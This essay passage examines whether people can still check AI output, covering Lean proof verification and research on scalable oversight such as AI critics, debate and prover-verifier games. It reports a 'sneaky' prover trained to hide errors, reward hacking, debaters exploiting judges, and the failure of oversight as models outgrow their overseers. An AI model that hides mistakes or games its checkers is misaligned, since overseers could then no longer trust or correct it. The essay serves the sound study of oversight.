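A security team can't safely ignore such reports, because a real flaw could affect a huge number of people. Better reading would not have helped much, since the team did recognise the false reports, but only after wasting time on them. The sender could produce a report in minutes and might earn a reward, while volunteers had to do the work of checking it. Stenberg ended the reward scheme at the end of January 2026 to remove that incentive.

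AI-assisted reports have also helped curl. In September 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find a long list of possible faults in its code, and the developers fixed about 50 bugs as a result. Reviewing that list took time too, but many of the faults were real.

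## Does a computer-checked proof still need human readers?

A computer can check that a proof is correct without anyone reading it, but a person still has to read the statement it proves. That statement may be two lines long, or it may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Anyone who wants to know why the theorem is true also has to study the proof, and mathematicians disagree about how much it matters if nobody does. Computer checking replaces human reading more completely than any other method, but it works only for claims that someone can state exactly.

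### How Lean checks a proof

Most recent work of this kind uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. It works as follows:

1. Someone writes exact definitions of the terms involved, such as "prime number". Many already exist in Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.
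2. Someone uses those definitions to write the statement of the theorem.
3. A person or an AI system writes the proof.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and theorems it has already accepted.

The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or how they found it. That matters because AI has made such proofs far quicker to write. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

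The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a burst of bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share the same bug. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, but Breitner had not seen one try unless asked to.

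Even a perfect kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended, as Lean's reference manual points out. The manual also warns about added assumptions. An author can declare any claim an axiom, which Lean then accepts without proof, or fill a gap with a placeholder called "sorry". A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a person has to assess any beyond Lean's three standard ones.

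### A flawless proof of the wrong theorem

Errors in a statement can be hard to spot. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. Buzzard wrote a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since Lean's kernel would reject any attempted proof of a false statement.

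It is more dangerous to write a true statement that is much easier to prove than the intended one. Suppose someone corrects Buzzard's version by requiring all three numbers to be positive. To avoid considering the same numbers in a different order, they also list them from largest to smallest:

- **Intended:** if a, b and c are positive and n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.
- **Written:** if a ≥ b ≥ c > 0 and n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

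The second version has a very short proof. Since a is at least as large as c, aⁿ is at least as large as cⁿ. And since bⁿ is positive, aⁿ + bⁿ is larger than cⁿ, so the two can't be equal. Lean would accept this proof, and the list of axioms would contain nothing unusual.

But it proves almost nothing, because in any actual solution c would have to be the largest of the three numbers. A reader could find the problem by trying n = 2. The same short proof still works there, even though 3² + 4² = 5² is a solution, which shows that the extra condition has excluded every case that matters. Reading the proof more carefully wouldn't reveal this, because the proof is correct.

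A paper's Lean code may also prove less than the paper does. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases (13%) the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper could easily assume so. Around five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically done the necessary checks for many of the papers.

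### The Riemann hypothesis

Checking went much faster for a more famous result. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean with no explanatory paper.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Their statement describes four checks:

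- **The statement.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines without errors.
- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- **The proof.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked on an exported copy, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers come with their own mathematical proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

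Only the first of these required anyone to read mathematics closely, and people had already done that. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported on a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. This is a strong safeguard against the kind of error in the Fermat example, because nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit a proof that didn't exist yet.

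*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check, at the University of Waterloo, of five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems behind them. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, and the proof was by Anthropic's own model. That would be a concern if this were the only check, but Rubinstein published the scripts, and others independently reached the same result.

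On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems, also written with Claude. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition passed Rubinstein's checks the next day, including a five-hour run in which six kernels accepted it.

At five seconds a line, the original proof would take about 23,600 hours to read, or nearly 12 years of full-time work. The compact edition would take about 106 hours, less than three weeks, and the readable edition about 417 hours. Five seconds is often not long enough to understand a line, and the readable edition may well be quicker to understand than the compact one, even though it is longer. Nobody needed to read any of the versions to establish that the theorem is true.

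### Errors in a proof by people

Human readers also miss errors in proofs, as a project by the company Axiom Math showed in October 2026. The project dealt with the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the original proof as roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

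The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a result the classification depends on. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, the group PSL₂(49) was a counterexample to a key claim in a 1986 proof. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, on a way around the gap that involved proving a new theorem. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though its proof was wrong.

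The error had stood for about 40 years in a subject with many expert readers. Huxiu's report adds that nobody had ever read the whole proof. None of the errors changed the final list of groups, so the experts were right about the theorem. But their reading had not made every step reliable, and a comparison of computer checking with human review should account for that.

The classification is a harder case than the Riemann hypothesis in one respect, because Mathlib doesn't yet define many of the groups on the list. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions behind Axiom's statement of the theorem, most of which an AI system wrote. At five seconds a line, reading them would take less than eight hours, compared with almost 60,000 hours for the whole project. But in November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

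Buzzard considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition accidentally described the wrong group, the list would probably be incomplete, and Lean would reject any proof that it was complete. This reasoning is persuasive for a list that has to match exactly, but it doesn't rule out an error that makes the theorem easier to prove, as the extra condition did in the Fermat example. So it would still be worth having a specialist spend a day or more checking those 5,600 lines.

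Such a reader has much less to read than someone who checks a 50,000-word report, but needs to know both Lean and group theory, and a single wrong symbol may matter. A shortage of these readers would come more from a lack of specialist knowledge than from a lack of general literacy.

### Certainty and understanding

The Lean checks settled whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Much of the debate since has been about what else a proof should provide. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Even Alpöge may not fully understand the proof. In his announcement, quoted in *Re* (Borretti, 2026), he describes guiding the work towards a promising approach before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

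Hales says he cares most about the consistency of mathematics and the support it gives to science and civilisation. A checked proof provides both whether or not anyone understands it. Certainty is also enough for some mathematical purposes. Mathematicians have proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they can now drop that assumption without reading the new proof.

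Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede take the opposite view in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. By that standard, 17 million lines of code don't count as a proof. But this is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the theorem is true whatever we call the code. Their standard also leaves it unclear whether the original proof of the classification counts, since specialists understood its parts but no one person had read it all.

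Their objection is stronger as a point about what mathematicians gain from a proof. People often value a proof because its methods help them solve other problems, and they can't use a method they haven't understood. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the proof follows a 1995 exposition written by mathematicians, so anyone who wants to understand the argument can read that instead. The Riemann proof had no such exposition when it appeared.

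The loss may be temporary. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theory blog, Persiflage (2026) tells students that understanding is the goal, and argues that people who do mathematics to understand it have much to look forward to. The proof has already become much shorter, and Lean can help people study an argument as well as check it. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes how Johan Commelin led a team that checked a difficult proof by Peter Scholze, who had lingering doubts about it. Its members simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze said Lean had helped in "navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

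Turning the Riemann proof into something people can follow will still take a lot of work. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims but doesn't yet prove any of them in full. The guide is written in ordinary prose, so Lean can't check it. If an AI-written explanation misdescribes a step, the theorem will still be true, but readers will misunderstand why unless someone compares the explanation with the code.

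AI-written proofs may therefore increase the demand for good mathematical readers. McBurnett quotes Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, saying that his field should put less emphasis on being first to prove a result and more on "proof digestion". This includes explaining results, refereeing them and eventually finding each one "its right proof rather than its first proof".

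Hurrying could make that work harder. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but warn that rushing to put all of mathematics into Lean would probably do lasting damage.

### Asking authors to explain their work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to test whether authors understand what they submit. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers fear a flood of submissions, more mediocre papers, and talks by people who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

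They describe their rules for the 2027 conference as experiments:

- Each author can appear on at most five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- An author has to explain each paper in a video.
- Authors and reviewers can use AI but have to disclose how they used it.

STOC's author videos should last 20 to 30 minutes, and at least one author must appear on screen. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch them, but they can reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This moves some of the burden from readers to authors. A reviewer might need hours of reading to find out that a proof makes no sense, but only ten minutes of a confused talk. But a fluent speaker could rehearse an explanation of a proof they don't understand, and a good mathematician may be a poor speaker.

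The rules did not keep the number of submissions down. STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Its public list has 1,665 papers. The limit might have prevented some submissions, but a cap on each author does little when many more people are submitting. If the 99 members of the programme committee divided the videos among themselves, each would have about seven hours to watch.

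Lean could relieve reviewers of checking whether proofs are correct. They would still have to judge whether a theorem is interesting or new, and whether its authors would have anything useful to say about it at a conference.

### Reports and ordinary software

Software is the most promising place to extend this kind of checking beyond mathematics, because a program is already written in an exact language. Instead of only testing a program on examples, a developer can prove that it has some property for every possible input. As with tests, the hard part is choosing the right property. For instance, a developer could prove that a compression program can always restore the original file. But a program that leaves every file unchanged also has this property, though it compresses nothing. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) use the term "specification risk" for the chance that a formal statement differs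 from what its author meant, and they leave responsibility for it with people.

A company's proof may also cover a model of its code instead of the code it runs. Lean's website describes how Amazon's cloud computing division checks Cedar, a language for setting rules about who can access what. Its engineers built a model of Cedar in Lean and proved that the model has certain security properties. They then test the real code by comparing its behaviour with the model's. The proofs give certainty about the model, but the tests can miss cases where the real code behaves differently.

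Much ordinary software never gets a full formal specification. Its users may want something "easy to use" or "similar to the old system", and nobody can prove a program correct until someone has turned those wishes into exact requirements. AI can help write the requirements, but a person who knows what the customer needs still has to read them.

Reports are harder still. In the imaginary report on flood defences, a computer could check that the sea wall has the same cost in every chapter and that the totals add up. An engineer could also use Lean to prove that if the water never rises above four metres and the wall is five metres high, the water will not flow over it. But the important question is whether the water will stay below four metres, which depends on measurements and forecasts. If someone had surveyed the wrong river, the proof would still be valid but the conclusion would be unreliable.

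A proof also couldn't settle whether the town should build the wall, because that depends partly on how much residents value the view and what else the money could pay for.

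## Can AI assistance let fewer people check more?

AI assistance can let one person check far more text, mainly by showing them where to look. In experiments, people who saw a model's criticisms of a summary found more of the flaws planted in the summary, and people who read a short debate about a story answered questions on it nearly as well as people who had read the story. AI assistance is much less reliable when nobody can quote decisive evidence, when several AI systems miss the same errors, or when people accept whatever the AI suggests.

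Researchers tested the four main methods between 2021 and 2024 with models far weaker than today's, so the experiments are a better guide to how the methods work than to how well they would work now.

### Summarising a book in layers

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, wanted to train GPT-3 to summarise novels without paying people to read them. The books averaged over 100,000 words. The method has four steps:

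1. A program splits the book into passages short enough for the model to take in.
2. The model summarises each passage, with summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joins several summaries together and the model summarises those. This repeats until there is one summary of the whole book.
4. People write or compare summaries at single points in this process, and read only what the model had to summarise at that point. Their work trains the model.

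Without the layers, someone would have had to read a whole book for each judgement, at more than 50 times the cost.

Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated AI summaries of it. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, but its summaries were on average clearly worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries from the individual steps, because mistakes in one layer carried over into the next.

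People who see only one passage can't catch some mistakes in a summary. In part of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's hand for a dance, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. Someone comparing the summary with that passage alone could easily have approved it.

Suppose each layer cuts the imaginary flood report to a tenth of its length, from 50,000 words to 5,000 and then to 500. Someone who checks only the last step reads 5,500 words, which takes about 23 minutes instead of 3.5 hours. But if the summary of Chapter 2 leaves out the £40 million sea wall, they can't see that Chapter 9 gives a different cost. To check every step, people would still have to read all 50,000 words between them. Layers therefore let several people share the reading, but they save labour only if people check just a sample of the steps.

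Current models can read a whole book at once, so they no longer need to summarise it in layers. The layers could still help a checker trace a doubtful claim in the final summary back to the passage it came from.

### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that points out possible errors in another model's output for a person to judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead readers. People working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and people who saw up to eight criticisms by a model found it 45% of the time.

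The readers don't seem to have become less careful about what they accepted. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when readers had help and 73% without it. But even with help and no time limit, readers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The models were also better at recognizing a poor answer than at explaining what was wrong with it, so they failed to explain some flaws they could detect.

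OpenAI then trained a critic for computer code, called CriticGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the main steps:

1. Contractors edited AI-written code to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. They ranked several criticisms of the altered code. Because they knew about the bug, they could easily see which criticisms had caught it.
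3. A reward model learned from the rankings, and OpenAI used it to train the critic through RLHF.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs, and don't mention weak reading.

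Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering CriticGPT's work.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without the critic, a second person rated a "flawless" answer that poorly 6% of the time. The criticism may have swayed the second person, which could explain some of the difference, but the critic probably did direct people to worse answers. About three in four of the problems it reported did not lead to a much lower rating, and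 a person still had to consider each one.

AI critics now review entire research papers. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, authors and reviewers rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). But 49% of respondents said the AI had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and gave too much weight to minor issues. These findings are opinions, and some authors may simply have liked a longer review.

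### How much reading can a critic save?

Suppose a report has 100 sections, three of which contain an error, and an official has time to read ten. If the official picks ten at random and spots any error in them, the chance of finding at least one is 27%:

1 − (90 × 89 × 88) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.27

Suppose a critic goes through all 100 sections and has an 80% chance of catching each error. If its misses are independent, it misses all three errors 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so it finds at least one 99% of the time. The official would have to read about 80 sections to do as well.

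The official still has to check what the critic flags. If the critic flags 10% of the sound sections, the official will have about 12 flagged sections to read, only slightly more than in the random sample. But if the official has only a 60% chance of recognising each real error the critic flags, the chance of confirming at least one error falls from 99% to 86%.

The 99% also depends on the misses being independent. Suppose instead that all three errors are of one kind, such as missing information, and that the critic catches either all errors of that kind or none. It still has an 80% chance of catching any given error.

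| How the official checks the report | Chance of finding at least one error | Chance of finding all three |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sections at random | 27% | Under 0.1% |
| One critic, independent misses | 99% | 51% |
| Two critics, independent misses | Over 99.9% | 88% |
| One critic, all or none | 80% | 80% |
| Two critics with the same blind spot | 80% | 80% |
| One critic, all or none, plus ten sections at random | 85% | 80% |

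A second critic with the same blind spot adds nothing, whereas a person who reads ten random sections still helps a little.

The critic helps the official less if the report's author has already used it. Suppose the first draft had 15 errors and the author corrected the 12 that the critic caught. The same critic may find none of the remaining three, since it missed them the first time. The official would then do better to check ten random sections, even though the critic caught 80% of the errors in the first draft.

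AI systems miss some of the same errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems. The best caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. If each system had missed errors independently at its own average rate, the chance of all 11 missing a particular error would have been about 0.015%, so together they should have caught all 100. The seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they used.

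This is the same type of error as the flood report's omission of the neighbouring town. Combining systems does help a great deal with other errors, and the best system cost only about 30 cents a paper. But that system made 512 comments on the ten papers, so anyone using them would have to read about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many were right. An AI model also did most of the scoring, and real papers may contain a different mix of errors.

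Panels of AI graders have a similar weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases in which a specialised grading model was confident but disagreed with the reference answer. In 82 of them, a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer. No panel was clearly more accurate than its best member. Some of the reference answers may have been wrong, in which case the models share fewer mistakes than these figures suggest.

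### Judging a text without reading it

Debate is the most direct test of whether someone can judge a text without reading it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two models defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments, and a judge decides who is right, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

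Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tried this with science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words:

1. Two copies of a model read the story. Each had to defend one of two answers to a question about it.
2. They argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words each per round, so the whole transcript had no more than 900 words.
3. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly.
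4. A person who had never seen the story read the transcript and chose an answer.

People who saw only the question and the two answers chose correctly 60% of the time. A debate raised accuracy to 88%, while a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, raised it only to 78%. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories answered 89% of such questions correctly, though Khan and colleagues expected readers to do better on the questions selected for their own study.

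The judges read about a sixth as many words as the story contained and lost little accuracy. They also had a good sense of when they were right. When the researchers kept only answers given with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose to 94% and 65% of the questions remained. An organisation could accept those answers and have someone read the full text for the rest.

The judges in the experiment, however, were given a clear question with one right answer, whereas the official with the flood report doesn't know which questions to ask. If neither debater mentions the neighbouring town, the official won't learn about it from the transcript. The judge also has to decide whether each quotation supports the claim made for it. When judges chose wrongly, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

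Verified quotations were also essential. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could make up a different version of the story and the judge would have no way to tell.

### What later debate experiments found

Later results are more mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that AI debates raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by about 7 percentage points, while a single AI adviser did not help overall. After a debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

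Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and used debates on little-known scientific and technological developments. They made sure that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after one debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a single adviser. The improvement is encouraging, but guessing would have given 50%. The two groups ended about 9 points apart, which could be chance because each had fewer than 100 people.

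Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident answers, raised accuracy to 65%. But using several judges for each question reduces the labour savings that debate is meant to provide. Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

A likely reason for the weaker results is that the debaters had no hidden text from which to produce verified quotations. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate did not consistently beat simply asking the judge when both sides had the same information, and evidence that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at finding the right answer.

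Style can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories they had not read. Rewriting one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or early repetition of key points moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The average effect across all debates may be smaller, because the researchers picked debates in which the rewriting had changed at least one AI judge's verdict.

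Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may have little to do with this gap, because each of the four stories had a fixed order and some mysteries may have been harder than others. More worryingly, judges did only slightly better than chance overall. The task was hard, since Liu and colleagues had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers most often believed guilty. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, which suggests that good judges rely on the underlying facts rather than the speeches.

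Researchers have also begun to use debate in training, with an AI judge instead of a person. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is about models that learn to earn high scores without doing the task properly. Carro and colleagues say it gave the first evidence that debate reduces this problem compared with ordinary AI feedback. They also cite a study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

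### Training models to write solutions people can follow

The methods so far help people cope with an output that already exists. Another approach is to train the model to write so that errors are easier to see, a property researchers call legibility. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first showed why this might be necessary. Training a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions long and hard to follow, and people who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

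The researchers then trained two models together:

1. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. A larger model, the prover, played two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earned one for wrong solutions that did so.
3. The researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included these solutions, and repeated the process.

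Over several rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones, so the training also produced a model that was better at hiding its mistakes. This second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The helpful model's solutions were more legible, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. A developer might avoid some of it by letting a model solve a problem by any method and then write a separate explanation for people.

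This kind of training needs problems with known answers, so nobody could apply it directly to advice on flood defences. The checker also still has just as many steps to follow. The table compares the work each method leaves for a person.

| Method | What the person reads | What the person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Layered summaries | One passage, or several summaries, and the summary made from them | Whether the summary is fair, without seeing the rest of the book |
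| AI critic | The criticisms and the parts of the text they concern | Whether each criticism is right, and what the critic missed |
| Debate | A short transcript with quotations | Which side has better evidence, and whether both left something out |
| Legibility training | The whole solution | Whether each step is correct |

### When the AI is far more capable than its checker

All of these methods require a weaker judge to supervise a stronger system, and there are signs that this gets harder as the gap grows. Kirchner and colleagues got good results when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did not work well either, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes.

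*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed in four games between AI systems. The systems were rated as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. When the supervised system was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 10% for finding malicious code that another model had hidden in a program, and close to 10% for the other two games. All the rates fell further when the supervised system was stronger still.

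The overseers in these games were AI models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about people. But people's abilities change slowly while models improve every few months, so the gap will probably widen. The results suggest that developers can't assume an oversight method that works today will keep working.

### Do people and AI do better together?

A person with AI help usually does better than the same person alone, but often worse than the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and others that pooled 106 experiments. Human-AI teams did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

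In experiments where people were better than the AI at the task, the two working together beat either alone, on average by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. Most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's chatbots, and their results varied widely, so these averages may not apply to people who check long reports.

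A trial with GPT-4 found something similar. Physicians with access to it scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently didn't make good use of a tool that was better at the test than they were, although the test used written cases and didn't involve examining patients.

A checker can make a good AI system's results worse. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right. A person who recognises all ten mistakes adds ten correct decisions, but if that person also overrules 19% of the right answers, the team loses 17 and ends up with 83. The 19% isn't an extreme assumption, because the professionals who judged AI answers to short reasoning problems rejected between 19% and 29% of the sound ones. As the system improves, it takes fewer wrongly overruled answers to cancel out the benefit of checking.

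People can also fail by deferring to the AI. Margondai and colleagues cite a field experiment in which recruiters with a more accurate AI tool read applications less carefully and made worse decisions than recruiters with a less accurate one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of the answer, models were about as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. The models had less success with people who were already confident of the truth. This suggests that subject knowledge protects people from bad advice, but confidence alone doesn't, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

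AI help may also reduce the benefit of having several checkers by leading them to the same opinion. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper gave the paper ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to establish the effect, but the result is similar to the growing overlap between reviews at ICLR.

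Some human-AI teams do better than either the person or the AI alone. McAleese's contractors kept most of the AI critic's thoroughness while removing some of the bugs it had invented. In the 2022 scalable oversight study, people had five minutes to answer questions about long stories, and those who could consult a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. In both studies, people could check the AI's suggestions against the code or the story. People are more likely to improve on the AI's work when they can look at the evidence themselves than when they have only the AI's opinion.

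### Does AI help make reading ability irrelevant?

There is a good argument that falling literacy will hardly matter. Even a large drop in literacy, by PIAAC's standards, might reduce the number of checkers by only about 17%. Khan's judges read a sixth as many words as the stories contained. If people checking reports could cut their reading as much, the smaller group could still check about five times as many reports as before.

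AI assistance might also let more people check outputs. Comparing two sides of a 900-word debate is close to a Level 3 reading task in PIAAC, and more than three times as many adults reach Level 3 as Level 4. AI critics are also improving much faster than any population's reading could decline. In 2022, readers with a critic's help missed more than half of the planted flaws in a paragraph. By 2026, a model could find 71 out of 100 planted errors in entire research papers for a few dollars.

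The main objection is that the errors left for people will be the hardest ones. AI can already find many wrong figures and faulty calculations. The errors that all of Litvak's systems missed were omissions, which a person can catch only by understanding the whole text well enough to think of what should be there. In a long report, this takes subject knowledge and the kind of sustained reading that seems to be declining among teenagers. AI help may reduce the number of readers an organisation needs while raising the standard they have to meet.

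That objection could weaken if future models learn to notice omissions. Litvak's tests used models from the first half of 2026, and nothing suggests that noticing omissions is beyond AI in principle. But somebody would have to show that the new models were reliable. A developer can plant errors in reports ("seeded" errors) and count how many a critic finds, but it can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. To discover the critic's other blind spots, the developer needs people who can read a sample of reports closely without the critic and find what the critic missed.

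The argument for AI help seems stronger for routine checking. An official with twenty minutes to check a 50,000-word report will almost certainly do better by using an AI critic and reading a few random sections than by skimming the whole report, whatever happens to average reading scores. These experiments don't seem to have measured participants' reading ability, so it is unclear whether AI help narrows or widens the gap between strong and weak readers.

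The argument is weaker for decisions where one missed error could be disastrous, and for the people who test the critics. Few testers may be needed, since a team that read one in every thousand reports in full could still discover that a critic regularly missed a certain kind of error. But the testers would have to be excellent readers who knew the subject, and employers have less reason to keep such people in practice as the critics improve.

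## How could future checkers be trained and kept in practice?

Employers can keep checkers in practice by having them do some of the work without AI. Regulators already require reactor operators and airline pilots to practise regularly. How to train new checkers is less clear. The closest trials tested reading lessons for schoolchildren and short courses for journal reviewers, and most of the gains were small or faded. Employers also have less reason to pay for training and practice because they get only part of the benefit.

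### Why better software can leave people less able

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the remedy for lost skill as straightforward in principle: bring back the practice that AI displaced. It is harder to decide how much practice is worth paying for. Gan and Gan study this with a model of an organisation where people and an automated checker, such as an AI critic, look for the same kind of error. Both add evidence, and in their model the evidence adds up when d′ is squared:

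(d′ together)² = (d′ of the people alone)² + (d′ of the automated checker alone)²

Extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty of it. Suppose two teams, one well practised and one barely practised, both wrongly flag 5% of sound work. By this formula, with the weakest automated checker in the model, the well-practised team would catch 87% of errors and the barely practised team would catch 53%. With the best one, they would catch 99.9% and 99.3%. A manager who saw only the figures for the best checker would have little reason to pay for practice.

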